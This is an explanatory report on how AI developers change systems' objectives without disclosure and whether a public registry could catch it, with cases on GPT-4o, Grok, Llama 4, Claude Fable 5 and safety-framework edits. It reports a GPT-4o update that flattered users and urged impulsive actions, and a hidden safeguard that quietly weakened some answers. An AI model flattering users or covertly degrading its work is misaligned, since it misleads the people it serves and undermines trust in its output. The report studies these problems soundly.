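# Detecting undisclosed changes to the objectives of AI systems: what a registry could catch

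## What an AI system's objective is and how it can change without notice

An AI system's objective is what its developer trains, selects or instructs it to achieve. A company that offers a chatbot, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT or Anthropic with Claude, may aim for correct answers, answers that users rate highly, or conversations that bring people back the next day, and usually aims for some mixture. Developers update their systems continually, often under the same product name, and an update can change the mixture without any announcement. Medicine has about two decades of experience with a similar problem. Researchers who run clinical trials record in a public registry what they will measure, before they know the results, and then often report something else. Whether a registry could help with AI depends on what can change and at which stage of a system's development.

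### How a developer trains, selects and releases a model

A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which the developer adjusts in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large amount of text. It can then continue almost any passage but is a poor assistant, so the developer uses a further stage, post-training, to make it a better one.

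OpenAI described its version of this process in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company first trains the model to imitate good responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the company scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The scores come from several *reward signals*, each measuring something the company wants.

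Training produces candidate models, and someone has to choose among them. At OpenAI, teams test many small adjustments separately and combine them into one updated model. Staff run it on fixed sets of test questions, check its safety and talk to it. The company then runs an A/B test, giving the new model to a small group of users and looking at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between paired answers and their patterns of use. GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, had five major updates of this kind in its first year.

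The *served model* that answers a user includes the weights, a system prompt (instructions that the developer places ahead of the conversation), filters that screen inputs and outputs, and often a router that sends each request to one of several models. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a *silent update* as a change to such a system that materially affects what users experience, without corresponding public disclosure. Under this definition, an undisclosed filter change that has such an effect counts even if the weights stay the same.

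An AI system's name is little help in spotting an undisclosed change to its objective. A *snapshot* is one fixed version of a model with its own identifier, whereas a label such as "GPT-5" covers a whole product line. Developers can switch some labels from one snapshot to another. Abraham and Bucknall found that the Chinese company DeepSeek kept the identifier "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

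### Five places where a developer fixes the objective

An AI system's objective is most visible in its *specification*, the developer's written description of how its model is meant to behave. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that the document plays a crucial role in training and is the final authority on the company's vision for Claude. They expect to revise it in important ways and note that some models for specialised uses do not fully fit it.

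A published specification can differ from the objective a system actually has. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the company's specification "an interface, not an implementation" because it describes the behaviour OpenAI wants and leaves out the training recipe, which may change while the desired behaviour stays the same. The specification usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of the present. Publication can also lag behind use. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) recounts that a user extracted a description of Claude's values from a newly released model, and that Anthropic confirmed it had used the document in training weeks before it published the full constitution. If a developer started training on a revised text that ranked its business customers' wishes above users' interests, and left the old text on its website, users would not hear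 about the change.

Reward signals come closer to what training actually does. OpenAI lists among its considerations whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like them. It stresses that the relative weighting of these signals shapes the resulting behaviour. As an invented example, suppose a user shares a poor business plan, and the model can write a candid reply or a flattering one. The candid reply scores 0.9 against the specification and 0.4 for likely user approval, while the flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the specification counts for 80 per cent of the total and approval for 20 per cent, the candid reply wins by 0.80 to 0.58. At equal weights, the flattering reply wins by 0.70 to 0.65. The flattering reply wins whenever approval carries more than four-ninths of the weight. Both signals are present throughout, so a published list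 of signals would not change. An unannounced change could be as small as a developer doubling the weight on thumbs-up ratings between updates.

A *launch metric* is the measure a developer uses to choose which version to release. It can favour behaviour that no reward signal encouraged. If a team trains ten versions on identical signals and releases the one that brings the most users back, it has selected for return visits without training for them. Daily and weekly return rates became key measures of success for ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises reporting by the New York Times. If a developer picked last month's version for accuracy and this month's for the return rate, users would have no way of knowing.

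The system prompt and the filters act after training, and a developer can change them within hours. To correct a faulty ChatGPT update in April 2025, OpenAI changed the system prompt on a Sunday night, while fully restoring the earlier model took about a day. Users do not normally see these instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 edition) acknowledges that users and outside software developers may not know that system messages exist, but it also commits the company to further transparency when it uses them to adapt behaviour significantly. A developer could add one line asking the model to mention the paid plan whenever a free user gets stuck, and the conversation would look normal to the user.

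Routing is the least visible of the five. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models and could not measure routing, because none of the nine discloses in its responses which route a request took. The objective lies in the rule that assigns requests, which may favour quality, cost, caution or something else. A developer could redirect emotionally charged conversations from a cautious model to a warmer one that keeps people talking, and every published document about both models would remain accurate.

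The objectives set in these places can conflict. OpenAI's October 2025 specification barred the model from pursuing revenue or upselling for the company as a goal. OpenAI later described that clause as a commitment to optimise responses for the benefit of users and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". A developer could keep such a clause word for word, train towards it in good faith, and still choose among the finished candidate models by how much time users spend with them, which would add a second objective that isn't public.

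### What counts as an undisclosed objective switch

An *undisclosed objective switch* occurs when a developer, for whatever reason, serves a version of a product that has a different objective from the version it announced, and does not disclose the change. This can happen even if the developer never published the original objective. OpenAI, for instance, has described the kinds of reward signal it uses but not the weight given to each. An undisclosed change to those weights would still be a switch, although it would contradict nothing on the public record and outsiders would have no baseline for detecting it.

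A model's capability can change while its objective stays the same. The model may get better at mathematics, or worse because the developer has stored the weights at lower numerical precision to save money, while the developer still trains and selects for the same things. If nobody discloses such a change, it may well be a silent update, but it is not a change of objective. Routing makes the distinction harder to draw. Replacing one model behind the router with a cheaper one of the same kind looks like a change of capability. Rewriting the routing rule to minimise cost instead of maximising quality is a change of objective, even though the user may notice worse answers in both cases.

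A model can depart from its specification without a switch. OpenAI gives four reasons why its models do not fully match the Model Spec. Training may lag behind the latest text, training may inadvertently teach something inconsistent with it, no training can cover every situation, and a model may generalise from its training in ways nobody intended. All four can occur while the developer's aims stay the same. But a side effect and a switch can produce identical behaviour, and one can cause the other, as when a developer deliberately adds a reward signal and gets flattery it did not want. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) lists as an open research question how to separate behaviour that results from a model's objective from behaviour that results from its training data. The definition of a switch therefore depends on what the developer changed, which makes it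 clear in principle but awkward for outsiders to apply.

Finally, a developer may make a *declared change*, which is a departure from the registered entry that the developer openly reports, with a reason. No such registry exists for OpenAI's specification, but the company's rewrite of October 2026 comes close to a declared change. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI announced that it had reorganised the document around five values, explained that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, and linked to a dated version. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had dropped most of its style rules and conceded that its models did not yet fully reflect the new text. Readers can compare the editions and object to the changes, but they cannot tell from the specification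 alone whether the reward signals or the launch metric also changed.

Developers can leave a change undisclosed without intending to deceive anyone. A team may regard a new weighting as routine tuning, fear that disclosure would help competitors, or not realise that colleagues have promised the public something else. OpenAI said it did not proactively announce its April 2025 update because it had expected the change to be fairly subtle. Some changes may be deliberately concealed, and the definition covers those too, but a remedy that required proof of intent would miss the rest.

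### The same problem in a clinical trial

In a hypothetical trial of a heart drug, 200 patients receive the drug and 200 receive a placebo. Before the trial begins, the investigators enter its design in a *trial registry*, a public database with dated entries. They name deaths at one year as their primary outcome, the one result by which they will judge the drug. This is *prespecification*, which means stating in a dated record, before results are known, what one will measure or aim at.

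A year later, 30 of the 200 patients on the drug have died, and 31 of the 200 on placebo, so the drug has made no visible difference to survival. At three months, however, the patients taking it reported less breathlessness. The investigators publish an article that gives symptoms at three months as the primary outcome and reports the drug as a success. Even if every number in the article is correct, a doctor who reads it will believe that the trial met its original goal, because only the registry entry shows that the primary outcome was survival.

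This is *outcome switching*, which means reporting outcomes that differ from the prespecified ones without declaring the change. It hides the deaths and also weakens the evidence for the benefit the article reports. Suppose the drug did nothing and the investigators measured ten independent outcomes. At the usual threshold, each outcome has a 5 per cent chance of looking like a real effect by luck, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Investigators who choose their primary outcome after seeing the results can choose one that looks like a real effect only by luck.

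A registry entry lets anyone willing to do the work check whether a trial's outcomes were switched. COMPare's *Tracking switched outcomes in clinical trials* compared every trial report published in the top five medical journals between October 2015 and January 2016 with the trial's protocol or registry entry. It counted the prespecified outcomes that were missing from the reports and the new ones that trial authors had added without saying so. The research team then wrote to the journals about them.

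An AI developer about to launch a system is in much the same position as the trial's investigators. It has already seen how each candidate scores on several measures, and it has an interest in the outcome. If it has told the public that it aims for helpfulness and then releases the candidate that users return to most often, it has changed the criterion after seeing the results. Outsiders see only the finished product, much as the doctor sees only the article, and without a dated earlier statement they have nothing to compare it with.

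Changing an AI system's objective differs from outcome switching in a clinical trial in three ways. Outcome switching misdescribes a drug but leaves the drug itself the same, whereas changing an objective can alter the product, possibly for everyone who uses it. A trial also ends, while a chatbot may change again next month. Finally, helpfulness can't be counted the way deaths at one year can.

### Three positions

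One response is to register objectives publicly. Before release, developers would file a dated record of what they train, select and instruct their systems to achieve, and they would declare any later departure with a reason. Another is to verify the running system, because a statement of aims proves little unless outsiders can confirm which model is answering and test how it behaves. A third is to have no register, because entries would be either too vague to breach or too detailed to keep up to date, and the duty to file them would burden developers and slow down repairs.

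Much of the disagreement is about facts. People disagree about whether an AI objective can be written down precisely enough for a departure from it to be recognisable, and whether outside tests could reveal that a developer had departed from its registry entry or someone would need access to the training records. Experience with registries in medicine bears on whether people check them and whether anything happens to those they catch. A new registry also has less to add if existing legal duties already cover the changes that matter.

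## Documented cases of unannounced changes

Five incidents between February 2025 and June 2026 have a public record of what the developer had announced, what it changed and how outsiders found out. Some fit the definition of an undisclosed objective switch better than others, and the last is mainly useful as a contrast.

### GPT-4o and the version called HH

OpenAI finished rolling out its faulty GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April 2025. Sam Altman, the chief executive, posted that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality". In BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o just got an upgrade that everyone immediately hated* (2025), Chris Smith asked how OpenAI had improved the personality, and why. OpenAI gave only slightly more detail in that day's entry in its *Model Release Notes*. It wrote that it had improved when the model saves memories and how it solves scientific and technical problems,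 and that "subtle changes to the way it responds" made the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations.

In its post-mortem of 2 May, OpenAI explained that the update had also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company had reason to expect this to help, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI came to believe that the new signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The resulting model was *sycophantic*: it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

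The launch metric became public much later, in November 2025, when *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reported it, drawing on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. A handful of candidates reached A/B tests. Users preferred the answers of one that staff called HH and, according to four employees, were more likely to return to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and warned that it felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly, but OpenAI released it anyway.

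OpenAI's own account of that decision is similar. In its post-mortem, the company wrote that it had weighed some testers' doubts against good test scores and positive signals from users, and had made the wrong decision. Its launch process had no test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec discouraged the behaviour. But the post-mortem mentions only "usage patterns", not the daily return rate.

Users noticed the flattery almost immediately. They posted examples over the weekend, including one in which the chatbot found potential in a "soggy cereal cafe", and late on Sunday Altman acknowledged the problem. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, known internally as GG. This was only a partial remedy, because Altman's post had complained about "the last couple of" updates, which included GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because going back further would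 have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. The release note for GG, from late March, had not mentioned agreeableness either.

Memory is almost the only topic that the April release note and the post-mortem share. The note covers technical problem-solving and a more proactive manner, while the post-mortem covers user feedback, fresher data and the balance between reward signals. Nobody could have learned from the release note that OpenAI was now training the model to win users' approval, even if every sentence in it was true. OpenAI conceded that the note contained too little information, and promised to announce even subtle updates in future and explain their known limitations.

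The flattery became public within two days and the reward signal after a week. The role of the return rate became public after seven months, and only because employees talked to reporters. The added reward signal is a clear case of an undisclosed objective switch, even though OpenAI did not intend the effect. The use of the return rate as a launch metric is a less clear case. OpenAI had been tracking how often people used ChatGPT since early 2023, so it may have chosen earlier versions in the same way. If so, the metric was undisclosed but did not change with this update.

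OpenAI's release notes since then contain many entries about tone and style, but none names a reward signal. They also have gaps. On 6 June 2025 OpenAI recorded that it was withdrawing an o4-mini snapshot it had deployed less than a week earlier, because automated monitoring had found more flagged content. The notes have no entry for the deployment. On 10 January 2026 the company shortened the time GPT-5.2 spends thinking at two settings, having observed that users prefer faster responses, and accidentally shortened it at a third. The only entry covering this is dated 4 February.

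### Goblins

Even a developer can take months to trace a faulty reward signal in its own training. ChatGPT users can choose a personality, and one option, Nerdy, had a system prompt that asked for a playful and "unapologetically nerdy" mentor. OpenAI trained its models for this personality with a reward signal that favoured the style. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that the signal also favoured metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures. Staff compared answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2 per cent of the datasets they checked, the signal tended to give higher scores to answers containing those words.

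OpenAI applied the reward signal only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training the model's use of creature words increased by nearly the same proportion with the prompt and without it. The reward led the model to produce the words more often, and OpenAI then reused some of the model's answers as examples in later training, which reinforced the habit in every personality. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins, which made such mentions almost 80 times as common per response in Nerdy as elsewhere.

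Users complained in November 2025 that the newly launched GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent, which did not seem alarming at the time. OpenAI found the link to ChatGPT's Nerdy personality only after GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, brought a bigger increase. It published its explanation on 29 April, about five months after its first count.

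By then OpenAI had retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. That model never offered the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, so the company added an instruction against them to the prompt in Codex, its coding tool.

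OpenAI had openly offered the nerdy style as a feature, and the mentions of goblins were a side effect, so this was not strictly an undisclosed switch. The case still shows how hard such causes are to find. OpenAI had the training records, the reward scores, the live traffic and a distinctive word to search for. An outsider could have counted the mentions but not traced them to a reward signal for one optional personality.

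### Grok's system prompt

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs a chatbot called Grok that answers questions on the social network X. It has advertised Grok as "truth seeking". In 2025 Grok's system prompt changed at least three times in ways that pushed its answers in a political direction.

In February, Grok's answers named Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation on X, but they quickly softened. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), xAI later admitted that a change to the system prompt had shielded the two men, and blamed a staff member who had previously worked at OpenAI.

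The May change was much more conspicuous. Grok began answering unrelated questions, such as one about a picture of a dog, with long passages about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory. Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, documented the pattern on 14 May, the day it began. The replies stopped within a few hours. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that someone deleted many of them and that xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day.

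xAI eventually said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" at about 3:15 in the morning, according to a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and violated company policy. Whoever made it had circumvented xAI's review process for prompts, as the company also acknowledged in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). xAI promised stricter review and round-the-clock monitoring, and said it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code.

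By 8 July users were accusing Grok of a renewed tilt to the right. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported that xAI had changed the prompt so that Grok would assume that media viewpoints are biased. If xAI was keeping its promise from May, the new instruction was publicly available on GitHub, though unannounced, which would make this a weaker example than the other two.

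Publishing the prompt is only a partial remedy, because a developer can change the same behaviour by other means. In tests in April 2025, Grok still did not repeat its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt was unchanged. The Decoder suggested that xAI might be using other methods, such as further training. The evidence is inconclusive, because an ordinary model update could also have changed the answers. When someone called for openness about these other controls as well, the xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin replied "Good point".

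xAI blamed individuals for both the February and the May changes, and outsiders cannot check this. Both still count as undisclosed switches, since xAI served the altered system to the public. But if the company's account is right, a duty to declare changes would not have produced a declaration in May, because the people responsible for declaring it would not have known.

### The Llama 4 that topped the leaderboard

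LMArena is a website that publicly ranks AI models by having users put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. When Meta released its Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025, it reported an LMArena score of 1417 for Maverick. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), attributes the score to "an experimental chat version". Developers could download Maverick that day, but not the experimental version.

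The experimental version differed in what Meta had optimised it for. On 8 April, LMArena called it "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons, in which the experimental version wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons (The Decoder, *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, 2025). The version that people could download came 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

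LMArena issued its statement only three days after Meta's announcement. Anyone could download the released model and compare its answers with those on the leaderboard, which is not possible when a company keeps its weights private. Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes in the company's favour that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. But nothing on the leaderboard indicated that the score did not apply to the model readers could download.

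Meta had also tested many versions privately. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of LMArena's main ranking, counted 27 private Meta variants in March 2025 alone, compared with 10 from Google, the next most active company. LMArena allowed this and did not require companies to release the models they tested. The practice raises the same statistical problem as measuring ten outcomes in a drug trial. If all 27 variants were equally good and chance in the voting typically moved each score by 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average. Nothing shows that Meta's 1417 was inflated in this way, but the leaderboard did not show the number of private variants, so readers could not allow for it.

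Of the five incidents, this one most resembles outcome switching in a trial. The published result was accurate, but it came from a model with a different objective from that of the model people received. Meta partly disclosed the difference with the phrase "experimental chat version", which most readers would have missed, though a careful reader could have followed it up.

### Claude Fable 5, a contrast

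Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card, a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards. In one paragraph, Anthropic said the model would be less effective at helping people develop frontier language models, the most advanced kind. Willison (2026) preserved the original wording in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know*. Fable's safeguards for cybersecurity and biology visibly passed a request to a less powerful model, but this safeguard would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic would detect the relevant requests and alter the prompt, steer the model's internal activity or apply small changes to its weights. It expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

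Readers found the paragraph within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports an outcry that included AI safety experts who usually side with the company. Critics objected that a tool should either do what a user asks or openly decline. The next day Anthropic apologised, said it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the safeguard visible. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's explanation that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because users can probe it for weaknesses, whereas it could target an invisible one more narrowly and release it sooner. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, defends the aim of keeping competitors from using the model but calls the original method a serious mistake.

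Anthropic described the restriction publicly on the day of release, and the version it served matched the version it announced, so this was not an undisclosed objective switch. But Anthropic hid each use of the restriction, so a researcher who received a poor answer could not tell whether the model had failed or the restriction had limited its answer. A registry of objectives would have listed the restriction from the start, so there would have been no breach to report.

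Anthropic disclosed the correction. Its *System Card* (2026) now begins with a changelog, and the entry for 11 June records that the company changed how the safeguard behaves and lists the sections it reworded. But the entry does not mention that the earlier safeguard was invisible, and the section that introduced it now contains only the new description. Anyone who wants to compare the old and new descriptions needs a copy of the earlier version from elsewhere, such as Willison's.

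A single paragraph in a very long document was enough to prompt a quick reaction, which supports the case for written disclosure. It is much less certain that anyone would have noticed the restriction from the model's behaviour, because it affected very few requests, on difficult technical subjects where a mediocre answer would not stand out.

### Edited safety policies and dropped evaluations

Individual incidents cannot show how often developers revise their public statements without pointing out the changes. The best count so far covers *safety frameworks*, the documents in which AI companies set out how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version he could retrieve from the twelve developers that have published a framework, and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. He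 counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, the threshold that triggers it or how strongly it binds the company. For each material change, he asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would learn of it.

In eight of the pairs, which contained 392 material changes, the developer had published an account of its revisions. These accounts omitted 118 of the changes. For another 134, the developer named the general class of commitment but not the particular change or its direction. The share of silent changes was therefore 30 per cent (118 of 392) if naming the class counts as disclosure, and 64 per cent (252 of 392) if it does not. The remaining four pairs all came from xAI, which published no such account.

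Google DeepMind had defined one danger threshold partly by a doubling of the pace of AI research. It removed the figure and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI had committed to continue enabling external research and government access, but the next version kept only a discretionary clause about outside testing. None of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned the change. Companies also replaced nine files with altered text under the same label or address, and two of those alterations were material.

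On the strict standard, 70 per cent of changes that weakened a commitment were silent, against 52 per cent of those that strengthened one. The difference appeared in seven of the eight pairs. Zhu suggests that the people who write changelogs may simply be keener to describe what they have added, and does not infer an intention to conceal. The most complete accounts were redlines, copies that mark every edit. Anthropic published these for five of its seven revisions but not for the largest, in which 58 of 86 material changes were silent on the strict standard.

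These figures depend a good deal on how one counts changes. When Zhu grouped them by document section instead of by individual commitment, the strict rate fell from 64 to 49 per cent. Language models did much of the coding and all of the reliability checks, and Zhu was the only person who coded changes by hand. When two other models recoded a sample, their labels often differed from his on whether a change was fully or only partly announced, but their overall rates were within a few percentage points of his.

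These edits are also not objective switches, because a safety framework governs when a company may release a model, not what the company trains the model to achieve. But an entry in a registry of objectives would be a similar document, written by the same companies and revised as their plans changed. Zhu's results suggest that a registry would miss many revisions if it only asked developers to explain them, and that it would do better to require developers to mark every edit.

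The Midas Project, a nonprofit, also brings individual edits to light by logging changes to AI companies' safety policies on a public dashboard, as Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes. No similar count has turned up for evaluations that developers drop from one system card to the next. Zhu excluded system cards because they report on a model at one moment. Six of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined publish safety comparisons between versions, but a developer can leave a test out, and a reader would have to compare the old and new cards test by test to notice.

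### The cases together, and the ones that are missing

| Case | Place of the change | What exposed it | Time until public | Undisclosed switch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Reward signals; possibly launch metric | Users' complaints, OpenAI's post-mortem, then employees | Behaviour 2 days; reward signal 1 week; return rate 7 months | Yes for the reward signal; unclear for the metric |
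| Goblins, 2025–26 | Reward signal | Users and staff, then OpenAI's own investigation | About 5 months from first count to explanation | No, a side effect |
| Grok, February 2025 | System prompt | Softer answers about Musk and Trump | Unclear | Yes |
| Grok, May 2025 | System prompt | Off-topic political replies | Same day | Yes |
| Grok, July 2025 | System prompt | Users' complaints and press reports | Unclear | Uncertain; xAI may have published the prompt |
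| Llama 4, April 2025 | Training and perhaps selection of the leaderboard version | Comparison with the downloadable model | 3 days | Yes, with partial disclosure |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Filter, with hidden changes to prompt or model | Readers of the system card | Hours | No, disclosed at release |

The table can list only changes that became public, so it cannot show how common undisclosed changes are. Most entries are there because a model behaved strangely enough that users posted about it. A change that made a chatbot slightly more inclined to recommend a paid plan, or slightly less willing to end a conversation, would attract much less attention. The table has no example of a changed routing rule, perhaps because developers rarely change such rules for questionable reasons or because outsiders cannot see when they do.

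The times in the table probably also understate how long changes typically take to discover, by an amount that nobody can calculate from the known cases. A change that takes three days to discover will appear in any such list, while one made in 2025 that takes three years to discover cannot appear yet.

Regular testing can find some changes that users miss. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repeatedly asks models from OpenAI and DeepSeek about more than 400 social issues and records when they refuse to answer. The system detected changes in company policy, including some that the companies had not announced. Refusals are relatively easy to count, but no set of questions put to ChatGPT in April 2025 would have revealed that OpenAI had favoured HH partly because people came back to it every day.

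## The case for registering objectives publicly

The public would not know that the return rate helped HH win if OpenAI employees had not talked to reporters. A public register would require developers to record such criteria before release. A dated entry shows what the developer was aiming for on a given day. Anyone can compare that baseline with a later entry, or with the product's behaviour, and see any departure from it. Users can then switch to another product, researchers can test for side effects, and courts can hold the company to what it wrote. Each of the proposals below supports part of this argument and takes another part for granted.

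### What a dated entry could contain

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) proposes a document for recording what a system optimises. Gilbert and Lambert's team object that existing documentation, such as model cards (summaries of a model's intended uses and test results), describes a system at one moment, even though developers keep retraining it. The choice of objective also matters by itself. They point out that the same traffic model will recommend different routes depending on whether its developer optimises for arrival time or for fuel.

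A Reward Report has six sections, which cover the system's basic details, the purpose of the optimisation, the people and institutions it affects, the technical implementation, the evaluation and the plans for maintenance. Several of the questions are directly relevant to undisclosed switches. The developer gives the dates between which a reward function is in use, lists the measures in it and explains how it scaled them against each other. It also lists any measures that it uses to tune the system but leaves out of the reward. These would include a launch metric such as the daily return rate.

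Gilbert and colleagues tried the template on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and planned to improve with feedback from users. They wrote the report themselves, using Meta's publications and help from its staff. They could list the thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, the reasons a user could give for a thumbs-down, and the automatic classifiers that flagged unsafe messages. But they could not find out how often Meta would retrain the chatbot, what would prompt it to, or how it would weigh the public's votes against labels from paid workers. They named three possible goals: keeping up a conversation, learning from feedback, and some mixture of the two within safety limits. They noted that Meta might later reinterpret any of these goals.

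People outside Meta filled in most of a Reward Report for BlenderBot 3, which is good evidence that someone can write a baseline for a chatbot. The gaps show which decisions Meta had not made public. But Meta had not updated BlenderBot 3 by January 2023, so the example cannot show whether such a record would stay current for a product that changes every month. Gilbert and colleagues also assume a willing developer, since nothing obliges a company to fill in a Reward Report.

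*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that obligation. National governments would keep registries of the most powerful models, and developers would file an entry before releasing one to the public. Most of the fields concern what a model consists of and what it can do, including its size, the computing power and data used to train it, its general architecture, its security and the results of the developer's own tests. The entry would contain very little about objectives. Developers would describe in a few plain sentences what the model does and what its main purposes are. The paper's example, "This model generates strings of text based on prompts", is true of every chatbot.

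The registry McKernon and colleagues propose has no field for reward signals or launch metrics, and it would miss most updates. Developers would group their models into families and file a full entry for a new version only if it clearly exceeded the family's most capable model, for instance by 20 per cent in size or training data, or came out years after the original entry. Otherwise they would need to register only the new version's name. A developer could therefore add a thumbs-up signal to an existing model and register the result without mentioning the signal. Developers would review their entries twice a year, less often than OpenAI updated GPT-4o. The public could look up only whether a model was registered, because McKernon and colleagues want governments to keep the contents confidential, both to protect trade secrets and to keep hazardous details from people who might misuse them.

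McKernon and colleagues designed their registry to help governments see which models might be dangerous, not to track objectives. Their design gives a register of objectives the legal duty and the date it needs, but almost nothing to compare a later version with.

A bill drafted for the US Congress by the policy analyst Dean Ball comes closer. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* would make specifications compulsory for developers of language models designed mainly for children, and for developers that have at least 25 million monthly US users and whose products minors might foreseeably use. They would have to publish the system's high-level goals, the rules it must never break and the order of priority among conflicting instructions, and describe how they use the specification in training. They would also have to keep a public archive of every past version,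 with a changelog that gives the reason and effective date for each substantive amendment.

Even this bill does not clearly cover the kind of change made to GPT-4o. Ball defines a developer partly as whoever determines a model's training objectives, yet no clause requires the developer to list them. The description of training has to cover only how the specification guides training, so a developer could leave out a reward signal based on users' ratings. Developers would have to update the document every year and before "material changes in features or intended use", but reweighting reward signals is arguably not a change in either. They could also redact trade secrets if they justified the redaction and kept the full text for five years. Ball's draft therefore strongly supports a baseline for intended behaviour, but it rests on the assumption that intended behaviour is the part of the objective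 that matters.

### How a baseline exposes a change

Gilbert and colleagues call the changelog the "key difference" between Reward Reports and other documentation for machine learning. Each entry gives the date of an update and the reason for it. Their example is an invented system that guides self-driving cars to smooth traffic at a Californian motorway exit. In April 2021, officials log a problem with how the system treats diesel vehicles and begin monitoring it. In June, residents of a nearby city complain that diesel vehicles are driving through their streets. The officials consult the changelog and work out that the system has been discouraging diesel drivers from using the exit. This is how a changelog should work, but the officials in this example record everything faithfully.

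A real system gives a less tidy picture. MovieLens is a film recommendation site that researchers at the University of Minnesota have run since 1997. Until version 4.0, in November 2014, it ordered films purely by the rating it predicted a user would give them. Gilbert and colleagues give the later formula as

score = 0.9 × rank by predicted rating + 0.1 × rank by recent popularity

Each rank runs from 0 for the lowest film to 1 for the highest, and popularity is the number of ratings a film received in the past ten days. Suppose an obscure film ranks at 0.95 for predicted rating and 0.10 for popularity, while a popular film ranks at 0.90 for both. The obscure film came first under the old rule, but it scores 0.865 under the new formula and the popular film scores 0.90, so the popular film now comes first.

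That is a small change of objective, and Gilbert and colleagues describe it in the section on the purpose of the optimisation. But their changelog entry for version 4.0 omits it, although the entry covers the new interface, the choice of recommendation models and a new source of film artwork. The entry also omits that the researchers, who had mostly evaluated their models for accuracy, now evaluated them for diversity and popularity too. Gilbert and colleagues had no reason to hide either change, so a free-text changelog is not enough even when careful people write it. A register would need separate fields for the reward and the launch metric, and developers would have to complete both at every update, even if only with "no change".

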